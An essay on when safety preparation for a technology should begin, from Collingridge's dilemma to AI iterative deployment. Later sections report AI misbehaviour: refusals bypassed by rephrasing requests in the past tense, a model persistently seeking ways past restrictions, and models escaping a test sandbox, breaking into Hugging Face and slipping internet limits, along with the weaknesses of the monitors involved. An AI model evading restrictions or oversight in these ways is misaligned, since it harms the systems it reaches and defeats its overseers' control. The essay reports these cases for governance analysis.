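# Can preparation for a technology be complete before it arrives, and when should safety work start?

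## What being ready means, and why timing is a problem

Preparing for a technology means developing what will be needed to keep its harms within acceptable limits: an understanding of how it fails, tools to catch the failures, rules, and organisations able to apply them. Scholars in the 1970s debated how much of this anyone can do before the technology exists, with nuclear power, smog and the car in mind. Most of the recent debate concerns artificial intelligence (AI). Some preparation needs only existing science and somebody willing to do the work, but some seems to require access to the technology itself.

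A physiologist described the danger of leaded petrol before the fuel was in general use. The European Environment Agency's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* recounts how Yandell Henderson of Yale told a conference in the 1920s, as the United States was settling on leaded fuel, that lead was as serious a menace to public health as infectious disease. He expected the poisoning to creep up on people slowly. Henderson could foresee the danger because lead was already a familiar poison. Parson argues more generally in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that a new machine may cause harm through well-understood flows of material and energy, since even disruptive innovation "does not disrupt the periodic table of the elements".

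Nobody could have given such a warning about a flaw that researchers later found in chatbots. Developers train language models, the AI systems that produce text, to refuse harmful requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that users can sometimes get round the refusal by putting the request in the past tense. To describe that problem in 2005, a person would have had to know that such systems would learn from huge quantities of text, that developers would add refusals in a later round of training, and that a refusal learned for one wording might not carry over to another.

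Even with leaded petrol, some of the harm could be learned only from use. Sutton's history of the fuel in *Chemistry World* describes how a researcher named Needleman measured the lead in milk teeth from thousands of children. Children on streets with heavy traffic had up to five times as much as children in leafy suburbs, and the more exposed children scored four points lower on average in IQ tests. His results began to appear in 1979. Henderson could name the poison half a century earlier, but he had no way to measure this difference in IQ.

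### The terms

*Readiness* means having the knowledge, tools, rules and organisations that keep a technology's harms acceptable. What counts as acceptable is a political judgement, and countries differ on it. *Complete readiness* means being ready without needing to learn anything more from the technology once it exists. A town with a trained fire brigade is ready for fires, but it would be completely ready only if the brigade had nothing left to learn from future fires.

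*Arrival* is the point at which a technology can first cause the harms that people are preparing for. Depending on the harm, that may be invention, first use or wide use. The lead additive arrived for the workers who made it when production began, and for the children Needleman studied when the streets filled with cars. With AI, the date is easy to get wrong because the leading companies have more capable systems in-house than any they sell. For harms that need only internal use, AI can therefore arrive before the public has seen the model.

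*Lead time* is how long a piece of preparation takes to produce a usable result. Preparation comes in two forms. *Direct work* addresses a specific safety problem and produces a method, a test or a rule. *Capacity building* increases what people can do later, for instance by training researchers, raising funds or founding an institution. Direct work can't start until somebody can describe the problem, whereas capacity building can start with much less knowledge. In 2005 nobody could have worked on past-tense requests, but a university could have trained the people who would later find them.

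### Whether preparation can be complete, and when it should begin

Whether preparation for a technology can be finished before it arrives is a separate question from when preparation should start, though people often confuse the two. It may well be true that we cannot make a technology safe until we know what it looks like, but it does not follow, as people often assume, that there is no point in starting before then.

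*The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) proposes a way to measure how prepared countries are for the possibility that an AI system is conscious. Nobody can yet prove or rule out that one is, so nobody can complete the rules for treating a conscious one. The paper still concludes that governments should build the capacity to deal with the possibility now, while designs and institutions are flexible. A sceptic could agree that the proof is missing and conclude instead that committees set up today will spend years on the wrong questions. Both sides would accept that preparation cannot be complete, but they would disagree about how long institutions take to build, how much early effort is wasted, and how much harm a delay would do.

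*The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) also describes two responses to the problem that people know least about a technology when they can shape it most. One is to keep regulation flexible so that it can follow the evidence, which leaves most of the work until later. The other is to study possible futures as early as possible, including which rules people might come to accept. Parson goes further and argues that where waiting risks serious harm, governments should sometimes impose controls before they know exactly which ones they want, provided that they can tighten or loosen them afterwards.

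Even if preparation could be complete before a technology arrives, that would not settle when to start either. If a safety test took six months to write and could be finished entirely in advance, a team could still wait until the year before arrival to start writing it.

### The dilemma of control

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, gave the classic account of why timing is hard. He wrote that controlling a technology is difficult "and not rarely impossible". In its early stages, when people can still control it, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify doing so, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". He called this the *dilemma of control*. Stilgoe's *Geoengineering as Collective Experimentation* (2015) quotes the passage in full.

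The word "warrant" limits the knowledge half to the claim that early observers know too little to justify stepping in, even if they know something. Collingridge also put the point more strongly, in a line that *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes: "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". Leaded petrol counts against that stronger version, since Henderson did foresee the need. It is consistent with the weaker one, because the United States adopted the fuel despite the warning.

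The power half of the problem is that once a technology has spread, investments, habits and interests grow around it and make it hard to change. Collingridge called this *entrenchment*. In a passage quoted in *Speculating About Robot Moral Standing*, he wrote that by the time people discover a technology's bad effects, it is often "part of the whole economic and social fabric". Other technologies and people's livelihoods come to depend on it. When Needleman published, the Lead Industries Association asked Congress to drop or delay planned legislation on leaded petrol.

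Entrenchment can also happen without a lobby. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling describe one of Collingridge's examples from energy planning, which he called the hedging circle. Planners fear running short, so they forecast high growth in demand and build large central power stations to meet it. Consumers respond to the plentiful supply by using more, the forecast comes true, and the planners take this as proof that they were right to build. Throughout the cycle, efficiency and smaller plants seem like the risky choice.

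Collingridge drew the dilemma from case studies. According to Parson, the main ones were nuclear power and the major sources of air and water pollution, with a longer historical review of the car. Genus and Stirling add prefabricated high-rise housing, large irrigation schemes in developing countries and the American space shuttle, some of which Collingridge treated in later books. Most of these are large, expensive and contested projects, and he thought nuclear power showed the dilemma most strongly. Such cases show well how a technology becomes hard to control, but they are poor evidence of how often this happens. Parson, looking back over some forty years of environmental and safety regulation, finds the dilemma real but less disabling than its starkest statements suggest. Collingridge did not think it hopeless either, and his remedies centred on choices that people can easily reverse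 if they prove wrong.

Collingridge also never says precisely what "early" and "late" mean, as Liebert and Schmidt (2010) point out in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*. They find that the dilemma rests on three assumptions, about time, knowledge and who holds the power to act. The last matters a good deal for AI, because Collingridge mostly pictured someone outside the technology, such as a government, trying to steer it. A company that trains a model can change it before any government knows it exists.

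### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues give the current official version of the problem. Their report is the second in a series that began after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on it. It covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task. These systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks is slow to appear and hard to assess. Policymakers may lock in ineffective or harmful measures if they act too early, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. The report calls this the *evidence dilemma*. It makes no policy recommendations, so it does not say which mistake is worse.

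The evidence dilemma closely resembles Collingridge's, except that he worried about the technology becoming entrenched, and here a bad rule can become entrenched too. Some current regulation, for example, bases the precautions a developer must take on how much computing went into training the model. That was reasonable at the time, but developers have since found that they can also improve a model by letting it use more computing while it works out an answer, which a threshold on training does not count. The best systems improve noticeably from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years. Legal scholars call this mismatch the "pacing problem", as *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) explains.

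The word "dilemma" may overstate how much of the missing evidence has to wait for the technology. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of language models that developers had tuned to sound warm. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well as the more reliable models on standard tests. Bengio and colleagues take this as a sign that some harms surface only once people use a system, which is a fair reading of the tests that existed. But researchers found the fault by looking for it, so a better test might have caught it before release. Some of the other missing evidence already exists inside companies that do not disclose their training data or the safety problems they encountered, and a duty to disclose might make it available, which waiting will not do.

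### The latest safe start

If a piece of preparation has to be in place when a technology arrives, simple arithmetic gives the last moment to begin it:

latest safe start = arrival date − lead time

If a technology will arrive in 2040 and its licensing body takes eight years to set up, work on the body has to start by 2032. That date is only the deadline. Whether to start sooner depends on what early work costs and how much of it will still be useful when the technology arrives.

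In practice people know none of the inputs well. The arrival date is a forecast, and for AI the range is wide. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues thought it plausible that progress up to 2030 would slow, continue at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically. The lead time is also uncertain, particularly for anything that needs legislation, and the two uncertainties add up. If arrival could fall anywhere from 2035 to 2050, and the licensing body could take five to twelve years, the latest safe start is 2023 in the worst case, which has already passed, and 2045 in the best case, which is almost twenty years away.

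Subtracting the lead time from the arrival date works only if people can do all the work before the technology arrives, and some of the work may need the real technology. If a test takes six years to develop, four of them in advance and two with the actual system, then starting four years ahead leaves a gap of two years after arrival, and so does starting ten years ahead. Preparation can be complete before arrival only if none of the work that matters needs the real technology. Otherwise, an earlier start cannot close the gap, though a weaker, earlier system that resembles the real one might narrow it.

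If somebody can choose to delay a technology, the same sum gives the earliest safe arrival date, which is the date the safety work starts plus its lead time.

People who disagree about timing tend to hold one of four positions. Some would wait until the technology takes concrete form, because they expect work on imagined designs to address mostly the wrong problems. Others would have developers build a series of gradually stronger systems and use what they learn from each one to make the next safer. A third group would start decades ahead, because they think some preparation takes that long and is useful even if unfinished. A fourth would forbid anyone from building the technology until the safety work is complete, because they think some failures would leave no chance to learn from them.

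## The case for waiting until the technology takes concrete form

The economist Robin Hanson has made the fullest case for waiting. He accepts that AI will be a large part of the world when it comes and will then deserve a good deal of effort, but he objects to making most of that effort long before anyone knows how the systems will work or fit into the economy. He gave his reasons in *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview with AI Impacts, and again in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, a June 2022 post on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He thinks waiting is the default for most problems, and that anyone who wants to start early on one has to show why it is an exception.

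### What waiting buys

People who wait until a technology exists can observe what they would otherwise have to guess. Someone working on AI safety in 2019, for example, had to guess what advanced systems would look like inside, who would sell them and on what terms.

Waiting also leaves more money for safety research. A fund that earns 5% a year above inflation grows more than fourfold in 30 years, so a charity that spends a million dollars today gives up over four million dollars of later spending. To justify that, a dollar of early work has to do more than four times as much good as a dollar of late work. This calculation slightly overstates the benefit of waiting, because researchers' pay also tends to rise faster than inflation. Early work can still be the better use of money, for instance if it trains the people who do the later work, but its supporters have to make that case.

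Hanson also doubts that people can do much for the safety of a system nobody has designed. Before building a nuclear plant, engineers consider everything that might break, and every pair of things that might break together, and change the design to avoid the worst results. But they work from a specific plan that shows the struts and pipes. Hanson told AI Impacts that people almost never manage this from an abstract description. His claim holds for the past-tense requests that get round a chatbot's refusals, but not for leaded petrol.

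Some people should still work on a distant problem, because somebody has to know enough about it to notice when it stops being distant. Hanson thought that ten people might be enough to think about general kinds of AI failure, and that a hundred probably would be. He objected less to the number of researchers, which was small, than to the share of serious thinking about the future that was devoted to AI risk.

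### Preparing for nuclear war in the year 1000

Hanson's interviewers raised a common argument for starting anyway, that a research field takes time to build and the problems it studies now may overlap with the ones that eventually arise. He answered with a thought experiment in which people in the year 1000 are asked to deal with today's problems, such as nuclear war, social media addiction or police intrusion on privacy.

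Scholars in the year 1000 did not know that atoms have nuclei or that splitting nuclei releases energy. They could not have guessed how many bombs a state might own, how quickly the bombs would reach their targets, or that fear of retaliation might keep each side from using them. A school of nuclear studies founded then would have had to pass its doctrine from teacher to pupil for more than nine centuries before anyone could check it against a real bomb. Hanson wonders whether anyone then could have foreseen treaties in which rivals agree not to build a weapon, and how they could have used the idea if they had.

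He concludes that people should build a field only just before they need it, so that the time it takes to build roughly matches the time left. He calls it "crazy" to be off by a factor of ten or a thousand.

Hardly anyone proposes to start a thousand years ahead. The example shows that this would be too early, but it doesn't help anyone choose between fifty years, twenty and five. Nuclear weapons also show how short the concrete stage can be. Scientists discovered fission at the end of 1938 and the United States dropped two atomic bombs in August 1945, so researchers who waited for the discovery before starting safety work would have had less than seven years.

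### Lumpiness

Hanson would support work centuries ahead in one situation. It depends on *lumpiness*, his term for the extent to which progress comes in a few large jumps instead of many small steps.

Suppose that human-level AI is on average 200 years away and that progress is as lumpy as it can be, so that a single discovery brings it about. The discovery has the same 1-in-200 chance of coming in any year. The chance that it comes within ten years is 1 − (199/200)¹⁰, or about 5%, and within twenty years it is about 10%. Even after a century without the discovery, the chance for the following year would still be 1 in 200, so people who waited would never get a better signal to begin. Hanson agrees that half a per cent a year is "pretty high" and that people who faced it ought to act now.

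Now suppose that progress consists of thousands of small steps. Lucky and unlucky steps largely cancel out, so AI arrives in 180 to 220 years, with practically no chance of arriving next year. If preparation takes 20 years, people can safely wait 160 years to start, even if AI arrives at the earliest date, and they can revise that deadline as they watch the steps accumulate. The average wait is 200 years in both cases, but people should start today only in the lumpy case and can otherwise leave the work to their descendants.

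Hanson thinks AI is much closer to the steady case. In every academic field, he says, the most cited papers account for a fairly small share of all citations. The best locomotives improved fairly smoothly from about 1800. On Overcoming Bias he added that jumps in a narrow technology even out across a broad one, and that "mental tasks" is an even broader category than energy or transport. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety writer who once shared a blog with him, instead expects a single system to suddenly outstrip everything else, which the two of them call "foom". Hanson doesn't rule this out, but he thinks people overestimate its probability. He is puzzled that so many AI risk experts have dropped Yudkowsky's scenario but still want to start safety work early.

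Citations are weak evidence for this, because they reflect how researchers assign credit rather than how much a system improved. A more serious problem is that small steps can have sudden effects, as in Hanson's own account of human origins. He thinks modest improvements on the chimpanzee brain, in watching, copying and speaking, took our ancestors past a threshold where they could accumulate culture, after which they advanced rapidly. Someone who measured only the brains would have seen no dramatic change before one species began to take over the planet.

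### Warnings and false alarms

If AI advances steadily, Hanson expects its dangers to appear first in small, survivable forms. People could make cars safer without foreseeing crashes, because crashes are frequent, local and fairly small. In his 2022 post, he imagined a taxi firm that uses an AI to schedule its cars. If the AI stopped sending cars to waiting passengers, the firm would soon notice and replace it. Firms and armies already guard against managers who stop answering to their owners, and he thinks liability insurance can protect bystanders. Schneier (2023), in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, takes a similar view from computer security. He quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who expects people to meet grumpy or merely annoying machines long before they meet intelligent and belligerent ones.

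People disagree about whether such warnings would come in time, and even a clear warning helps only if somebody can act on it. The taxi firm can act because it has other schedulers. If it had relied on one AI for ten years and let its human schedulers go, switching would be slow and costly, which is the entrenchment that worried Collingridge.

Hanson's last reason for waiting is that early alarms make people less likely to believe later ones. Enthusiasts have said for fifty years that the time for space colonisation is now, and he fears that nobody will believe it when the time really comes. People have been warning about robots for even longer. An engineer who says that a certain pipe will burst soon loses her reputation if it holds, but she can say that a type of nuclear plant could fail, and that somebody should fix it, without losing her reputation if nothing happens.

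This is a good reason to avoid loud predictions, but researchers can work on a problem early without making any. Hanson partly agrees, since he would worry less if AI risk had a hundred experts and no crowd of fans. He cites computer security, where careful experts give measured warnings that are roughly right. He adds that most firms ignore them, which suggests that credibility does not lead to much action either.

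### Mars and the turbojet

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, made a shorter version of the case in early 2015. He told an interviewer in Splinter's *The case against killer robots* that he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He said both problems might be real in hundreds or thousands of years, but he did not know how to work on them productively now. The better-known wording, about "killer robots", comes from a March 2016 conference in San Francisco, which Higginbotham (2016) covered in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*.

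Ng compared the dangers of AI to overpopulation on Mars, which would build up slowly. Settlers could track their population every year and would have generations to respond. His comparison therefore assumes that AI is far off and that its dangers would grow gradually, but he argued only for the first assumption.

At a press event in Paris in June 2023, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said that worrying about the safety of human-level AI was like asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). Nobody had invented the turbojet yet, and engineers later made it extremely reliable. In TIME's interview *Yann LeCun*, he said that this reliability had taken decades of fine-tuning, and that nobody yet had a good superintelligent AI design to fine-tune.

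TIME's editors added a note to LeCun's answer, pointing out that the trial and error that made flying safe also killed thousands of passengers. After an air crash, people are still alive to find the cause and fix other aircraft. If a superintelligent system failed in a way that left nobody able to correct it, developers could not spend decades improving it. LeCun argues that developers would not switch on an untested superintelligence, just as nobody would send an untested jet across the Atlantic with a thousand people aboard. But in the same interview, he does some of the early safety work that his comparison makes sound pointless. He explains how he would make a superintelligent system safe, though nobody has built one yet, by hard-wiring objectives that it could not violate.

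### Possible futures treated as present problems

Philosophers had a similar argument about nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules. In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) objects to a pattern of reasoning he found in much of the writing on its ethics. An author starts with a bare possibility, such as that machines might one day read thoughts from the brain, and moves to a consequence that seems to need attention now, such as a threat to privacy. By the end of the sentence, the author is treating the possibility as a fact, although nobody has shown that it is likely. Nordmann calls this "foreshortening the conditional". Another of his examples is the proposal to change criminal codes so that machines can be held responsible.

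He does not object to every sentence that begins with "if". For example, people say that the Netherlands will be under water within decades if global warming continues. They then ask whether the trend will continue and how to stop it, which are questions about the present that somebody can investigate.

Nordmann's main practical worry is that attention to ethical questions is limited. In *Mind the gap revisited*, Nordmann and Rip (2009) point out that ethicists wrote about brain implants that would expose people's thoughts but mostly overlooked deep-brain stimulation, a treatment for Parkinson's disease that can also alter mood and even personality. Some defenders of speculation had argued that it is better to raise an irrelevant concern than to be unprepared. Nordmann and Rip answer that this leaves out what else the ethicists could have done with their time. Horner, who writes on computer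 ethics, adds that moral values change as well as machines, so people cannot make some moral decisions in advance.

The New Atlantis' *Nanoethics as a Discipline?* also argues that the scrutiny came too early. Bioethics developed around medicine and biotechnology that already existed, whereas much of nanoethics concerned machines that might prove impossible. But one fact in the article counts against waiting until a technology is concrete. Synthetic nanomaterials already existed in 2002, and the field had more than 12,000 citations a year, but when a team at Rice University looked that year for toxicology studies devoted to these materials, it found none.

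A reasonable reply to Nordmann accepts part of his argument. Ethicists can limit themselves to systems that plausibly extend existing ones, used by institutions much like today's, and ask what hazards such a system would create if somebody built it. This gives them something real to examine without requiring them to predict that the system will come. Researchers studying discrimination by machine learning, for example, showed early on that careless use of these systems in decisions about people would disadvantage minorities. They proposed remedies and opposed the systems they considered beyond repair. The harm so far seems smaller than a reader of that early work might have feared. The warnings may be part of the reason, though nobody can observe what would have happened without them.

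Someone who argues this way can agree with Nordmann that it is usually better to wait for evidence about systems unlike anything that exists. Grunwald, a philosopher of technology, also accepts speculation, but as exploratory philosophy rather than applied ethics. The remaining dispute is over how much of advanced AI people can already see. If it comes from the same companies and broadly the same methods as current systems, people can study much of it now.

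### Safety measures that postpone a failure

There is a stranger argument that some safety work is worse than useless. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall and who asks for chalk when she is four feet up. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't stop her from falling, so giving it to her turns a fall that would break a few bones into one that could kill her.

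The three philosophers then apply this to AI:

1. A safety failure will happen at some point. They suggest counting any event that directly causes 10,000 deaths or more.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse they expect things to be.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure, because they put the failure off while the systems grow stronger.
4. Nobody should do what they expect to make things worse.

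It follows that nobody should provide the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, because the reasoning looks sound but the conclusion looks absurd. They list three kinds of reply. *Optimists* deny that failure is certain, because safety might improve faster than danger grows. *Mitigators* accept that AI will fail but would limit the damage, as a net does for a climber who falls. *Holists* look beyond the first failure. They argue that people might learn from it, that the benefits of AI might outweigh it, or that a catastrophe might be coming anyway, in which case smaller disasters before it are still worth preventing.

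Cappelen and colleagues think all three replies face the same obstacles. Every safeguard depends at some point on fallible people or devices. Near-perfect safety needs very fine control, which isn't needed to cause damage. Even if safety and danger were evenly matched, danger would sooner or later get ahead by chance, perhaps when the systems had become very powerful.

The argument depends mostly on the assumption that failure is certain. Suppose, for illustration, that the damage from a failure doubles every year, and that a safety measure postpones the failure from year three to year six. The damage rises from 8 units to 64, so if failure is certain, the measure is a mistake. But if the measure also has a 90% chance of preventing the failure, the expected damage falls to 6.4 units. The measure breaks even if its chance of preventing the failure is 87.5%. With a delay of ten years instead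 of three, that figure would be 99.9%, which is why the difficulty of achieving near-perfect safety matters so much to the argument.

Cappelen and colleagues also concede that the size of the first failure can be the wrong measure. If a terrorist is going to attack a village, a town and a city, and only the village can be saved, saving it is right even though it makes his first attack larger.

The argument applies best to quick fixes that let a project continue without making anyone better able to control it. Such fixes could also hide the small failures that Hanson expects to serve as warnings. The argument is much weaker against research that helps developers judge when to stop, since that research need not prolong the project.

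### Hanson's rule with a nearer date

In 2019 Hanson estimated that human-level AI was at least a century away, and possibly several. He based this on how far experienced researchers thought their own specialities had come in twenty years, which he trusted more than their guesses about AI as a whole. His estimate now looks too long. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the forecasts under discussion now range from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and later dates come mainly from people who expect current methods to fail.

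Hanson's rule still applies when the arrival date changes, because it compares the time left with the time preparation takes. Suppose a research field takes 15 years to build. Hanson was right to tell people in 2019 to wait if AI will arrive in 2119, but if it will arrive in 2034, his rule means they should have started in 2019.

People can't apply the rule without a fairly good idea of when the technology will arrive. Starting too early wastes some money and talent, but the years lost by starting too late can't be recovered. Hanson suggested a tracking system to show when to start. One source he favoured rates how automated each of some 800 kinds of American job is. He admitted that these ratings track ordinary effects and not extreme possibilities. They also change only after firms have adopted a technology, whereas a field that takes 15 years to build needs a warning 15 years before the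 technology arrives.

Once arrival is near, most of Hanson's reasons for waiting become reasons to work. Money saved for two years at 5% grows by only about 10%. Engineers can take apart real systems and study their failures. In the interview, he said field building and public motivation should begin when AI is close. Anyone who follows his rule and accepts the current forecasts should therefore want far more than a hundred people working on AI safety, most of them on faults in existing systems.

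Someone could still object that current systems are not the relevant ones. LeCun told TIME that language models were an "off-ramp" from the road to truly intelligent machines. Ng said in 2015 that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms, and pointed to translation programs that had been trained on more text than any person could read and still translated far worse than people do. Ng's translation example is now out of date, but the objection shows that the rule lacks a test for which systems are close enough to the real thing to count as its concrete form.

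The rule also helps little when preparation takes longer than the time left. People can then only start at once and accept that they won't be finished when the technology arrives, or try to delay it.

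## The case for learning as the technology develops

Some people think preparation for a technology cannot stop when it arrives, because much of the knowledge that makes it safe comes from building and running it. They would start with whatever people can work out in advance, then keep preparing while engineers develop the technology and for as long as anyone uses it. They never expect to be completely ready, and care more about how soon people notice mistakes and how easily they can correct them.

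### Collingridge's remedies

Collingridge held this view, though Genus and Stirling complain that many writers who quote his dilemma leave it out. He followed the philosopher Karl Popper in treating error as unavoidable. Since people cannot know which decisions will turn out wrong, he wanted them to prefer *corrigible* ones, meaning those that are cheap and quick to reverse. He called the cost of correcting a mistaken decision its *control cost*. Where nobody can estimate this, he advised choosing the option with the lowest fixed costs, so that people lose less if they have to abandon it.

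Collingridge favoured small units over large ones because it is easier to stop building them when circumstances change. Suppose an electricity company expects to need 1,000 megawatts of new capacity within ten years. It can order one large power station, or build a 100-megawatt station every year. If demand stops growing after three years, the company with small stations has built three and can cancel the rest, while the other has committed its money to a plant it doesn't need. The small stations may cost more per megawatt, but the extra money buys the option to stop. Collingridge looked for four signs of an inflexible technology: long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. Training the most advanced AI models involves at least the last three.

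His other remedies follow the same logic. He recommends keeping several technologies available for the same job, so that none becomes indispensable. He also recommends choosing designs that tolerate error, so that people can find and fix a mistake quickly and end up almost as well off as if they had chosen correctly. To limit entrenchment, he recommends that people keep examining technologies that have already spread and be prepared to reverse even deep commitments.

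Collingridge also wanted experts to disagree in public. In the 1930s a scientist named Kehoe dominated research on lead in the environment, and his findings determined a safe exposure limit that proved wrong. Rival experts with equal funding might have caught the error sooner. The same problem can arise with any technology whose owners hold most of the evidence about it.

This approach works best when people can make decisions in small steps, and Collingridge advised them to avoid decisions they can't make that way. Genus and Stirling point out that climate change may call for large, urgent decisions. They also find that Collingridge never explained how the people a technology affects would get a say in controlling it.

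### Ethics before, during and after

James Moor, an American philosopher of computing, came to a similar view from ethics. In the 1980s he had written about *policy vacuums*, which arise when computers make something possible that no existing rule covers. Computer programs, for example, did not fit easily into any existing model of intellectual property. In 2005 he turned to nanotechnology, genetic technology and neurotechnology, and argued for a *dynamic* ethics, in which people examine a technology before, during and after its development. He wanted ethicists to work closely with developers and give them more practical guidance than an abstract theory can.

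Nordmann thought that ethicists had started on nanotechnology too early. Moor and his co-author John Weckert thought they should start early because it was undeveloped, as long as the scrutiny continued once people were using it. An early start also lets people ask what they want from a technology. Weckert has since given the example of a crop sprayer with cameras that pick out individual weeds, so the farmer uses much less herbicide. Someone who reviewed the sprayer in use would record a benefit. But the sprayer also helps sustain very large single-crop farms. Before farmers have bought the equipment, people can discuss more freely whether they want such farms.

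### Anticipation and resilience

Someone who accepts all this still has to decide how much effort to put into preparing in advance and how much to hold in reserve. In 1988 the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky described this as a choice between *anticipation* and *resilience*. Anticipation means predicting particular dangers and preventing them. Resilience is the ability to cope with and recover from dangers that nobody predicted. A city that raises its sea wall is anticipating a flood. Spare money, trained crews and empty hospital beds make it more resilient, because they help it respond to a flood, a fire or an epidemic.

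Wildavsky thought anticipation made sense when people understood a danger well and knew how to prevent it, but he doubted that most dangers from new technology were like this. People who try to prevent every harm they can imagine spend much of their money on harms that never come, and they miss what they would have learned from small mistakes.

In 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that governments should rely mainly on resilience against catastrophic risks from AI and pay for research that reduces uncertainty. They regard AI as a *normal technology*, one that will change society over decades and under human control, as electricity and the internet did. Electric power took nearly forty years to show up in productivity figures, because owners first had to redesign their factories around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly too, especially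 where mistakes are dangerous, which would leave time to learn. They think drastic measures to contain a superintelligence would make things worse if AI turns out to be normal.

One of their examples is a tool that the software company Epic built to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis. The fault came to light when hospitals used the tool, but someone might have found it before any hospital bought the tool by checking when each piece of information would become available.

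### Release, observe, correct, release again

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, has an official policy of learning from use, which it calls *iterative deployment*. It explained why in a March 2025 statement, *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company used to expect AGI, meaning AI that matches people across nearly all mental work, to arrive in a sudden jump. On that view, developers could practise for AGI only by treating weak systems as if they were dangerous, so OpenAI held back GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of misuse. It now expects AGI to be one point in a series of steadily more useful systems. If that is right, developers can use what they learn from each system to make the next one safe.

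In each cycle, the company releases a system, perhaps only to a few people, and watches how it fails. It then corrects the faults and writes tests for them. Finally, it gives more people access, or releases a stronger system and begins again.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company discovered and responded to safety failures during internal use of a model that year. Some staff were using the model, which could work alone for very long periods and had recently disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. Earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way past it. OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed this behavior, so the company withdrew access. It turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. It also built a monitor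 that follows a whole session, because a series of steps can add up to something forbidden even if each one looks harmless.

OpenAI then replayed some of the earlier situations with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be minor. Staff regained limited access. It would have been hard to write good tests for this behaviour before there was a model persistent enough to show it. But the replay covered only kinds of failure that had already happened.

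OpenAI accepts that lessons from one model may not hold for the next. In the 2025 statement, it called them useful but not definitive, and said it might limit a risky system to trusted users. Two years earlier, in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, it said that the harms of deployment might one day outweigh the benefits, and that it would then change its plans significantly.

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, objected to the burden of proof in the company's 2025 statement, which he said favours releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of superintelligence, replied in *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* that the company's plan rests on unproven assumptions that OpenAI should be responsible for proving.

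### What the cycle needs

Iterative deployment can work only if errors are small enough to survive, people can see the harm, and the developer is willing to stop. A rough sum connects these conditions. If a fault goes on doing damage until somebody intervenes, then:

total damage = damage per day × (days to notice + days to stop)

Suppose a fault does one unit of damage a day, and the developer takes 50 days to notice it and another 10 to stop it, for a total of 60 units. If a fault in the next system can do ten times as much damage a day, the developer has to notice and stop it within six days to keep the total from rising. Developers therefore have to shorten their response times at least as fast as their systems become more dangerous. This calculation doesn't cover a single error that nobody could recover from, which is why some people would finish the safety work before building.

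### OpenAI's September pause

In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI responded by pausing some of its training for two weeks and greatly expanding its monitoring. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing it covers. OpenAI then replayed the July incident to test whether the new system would have caught it. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in the replay the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the break-in at Hugging Face.

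A real test followed on 20 September, when a model in training got through a gap in its internet restrictions and sent a query to a public chatbot. The monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a reviewer began looking at it three minutes later, but the run continued for about two and a half hours. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, the run had not stopped automatically, and there was confusion over whether it should have.

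OpenAI ended that run and later halted training and evaluation of all its most capable models. According to a company statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October. But *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates the decision to 25 September, so the wider halt may have lasted only about six days.

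The incident also exposed a flaw in OpenAI's *safety case*, a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, the company acknowledged that its argument assumed the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false and the second was only partly true. OpenAI found other cases in which agents had reached outside services, and its monitoring had underrated the seriousness of some of them. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that some alerts were also misread, because an agent's failure to get the information it was looking for was taken as a sign that it had never got out. Writing the assumptions down helped OpenAI see which part of its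 argument was wrong, though it did not prevent the failure.

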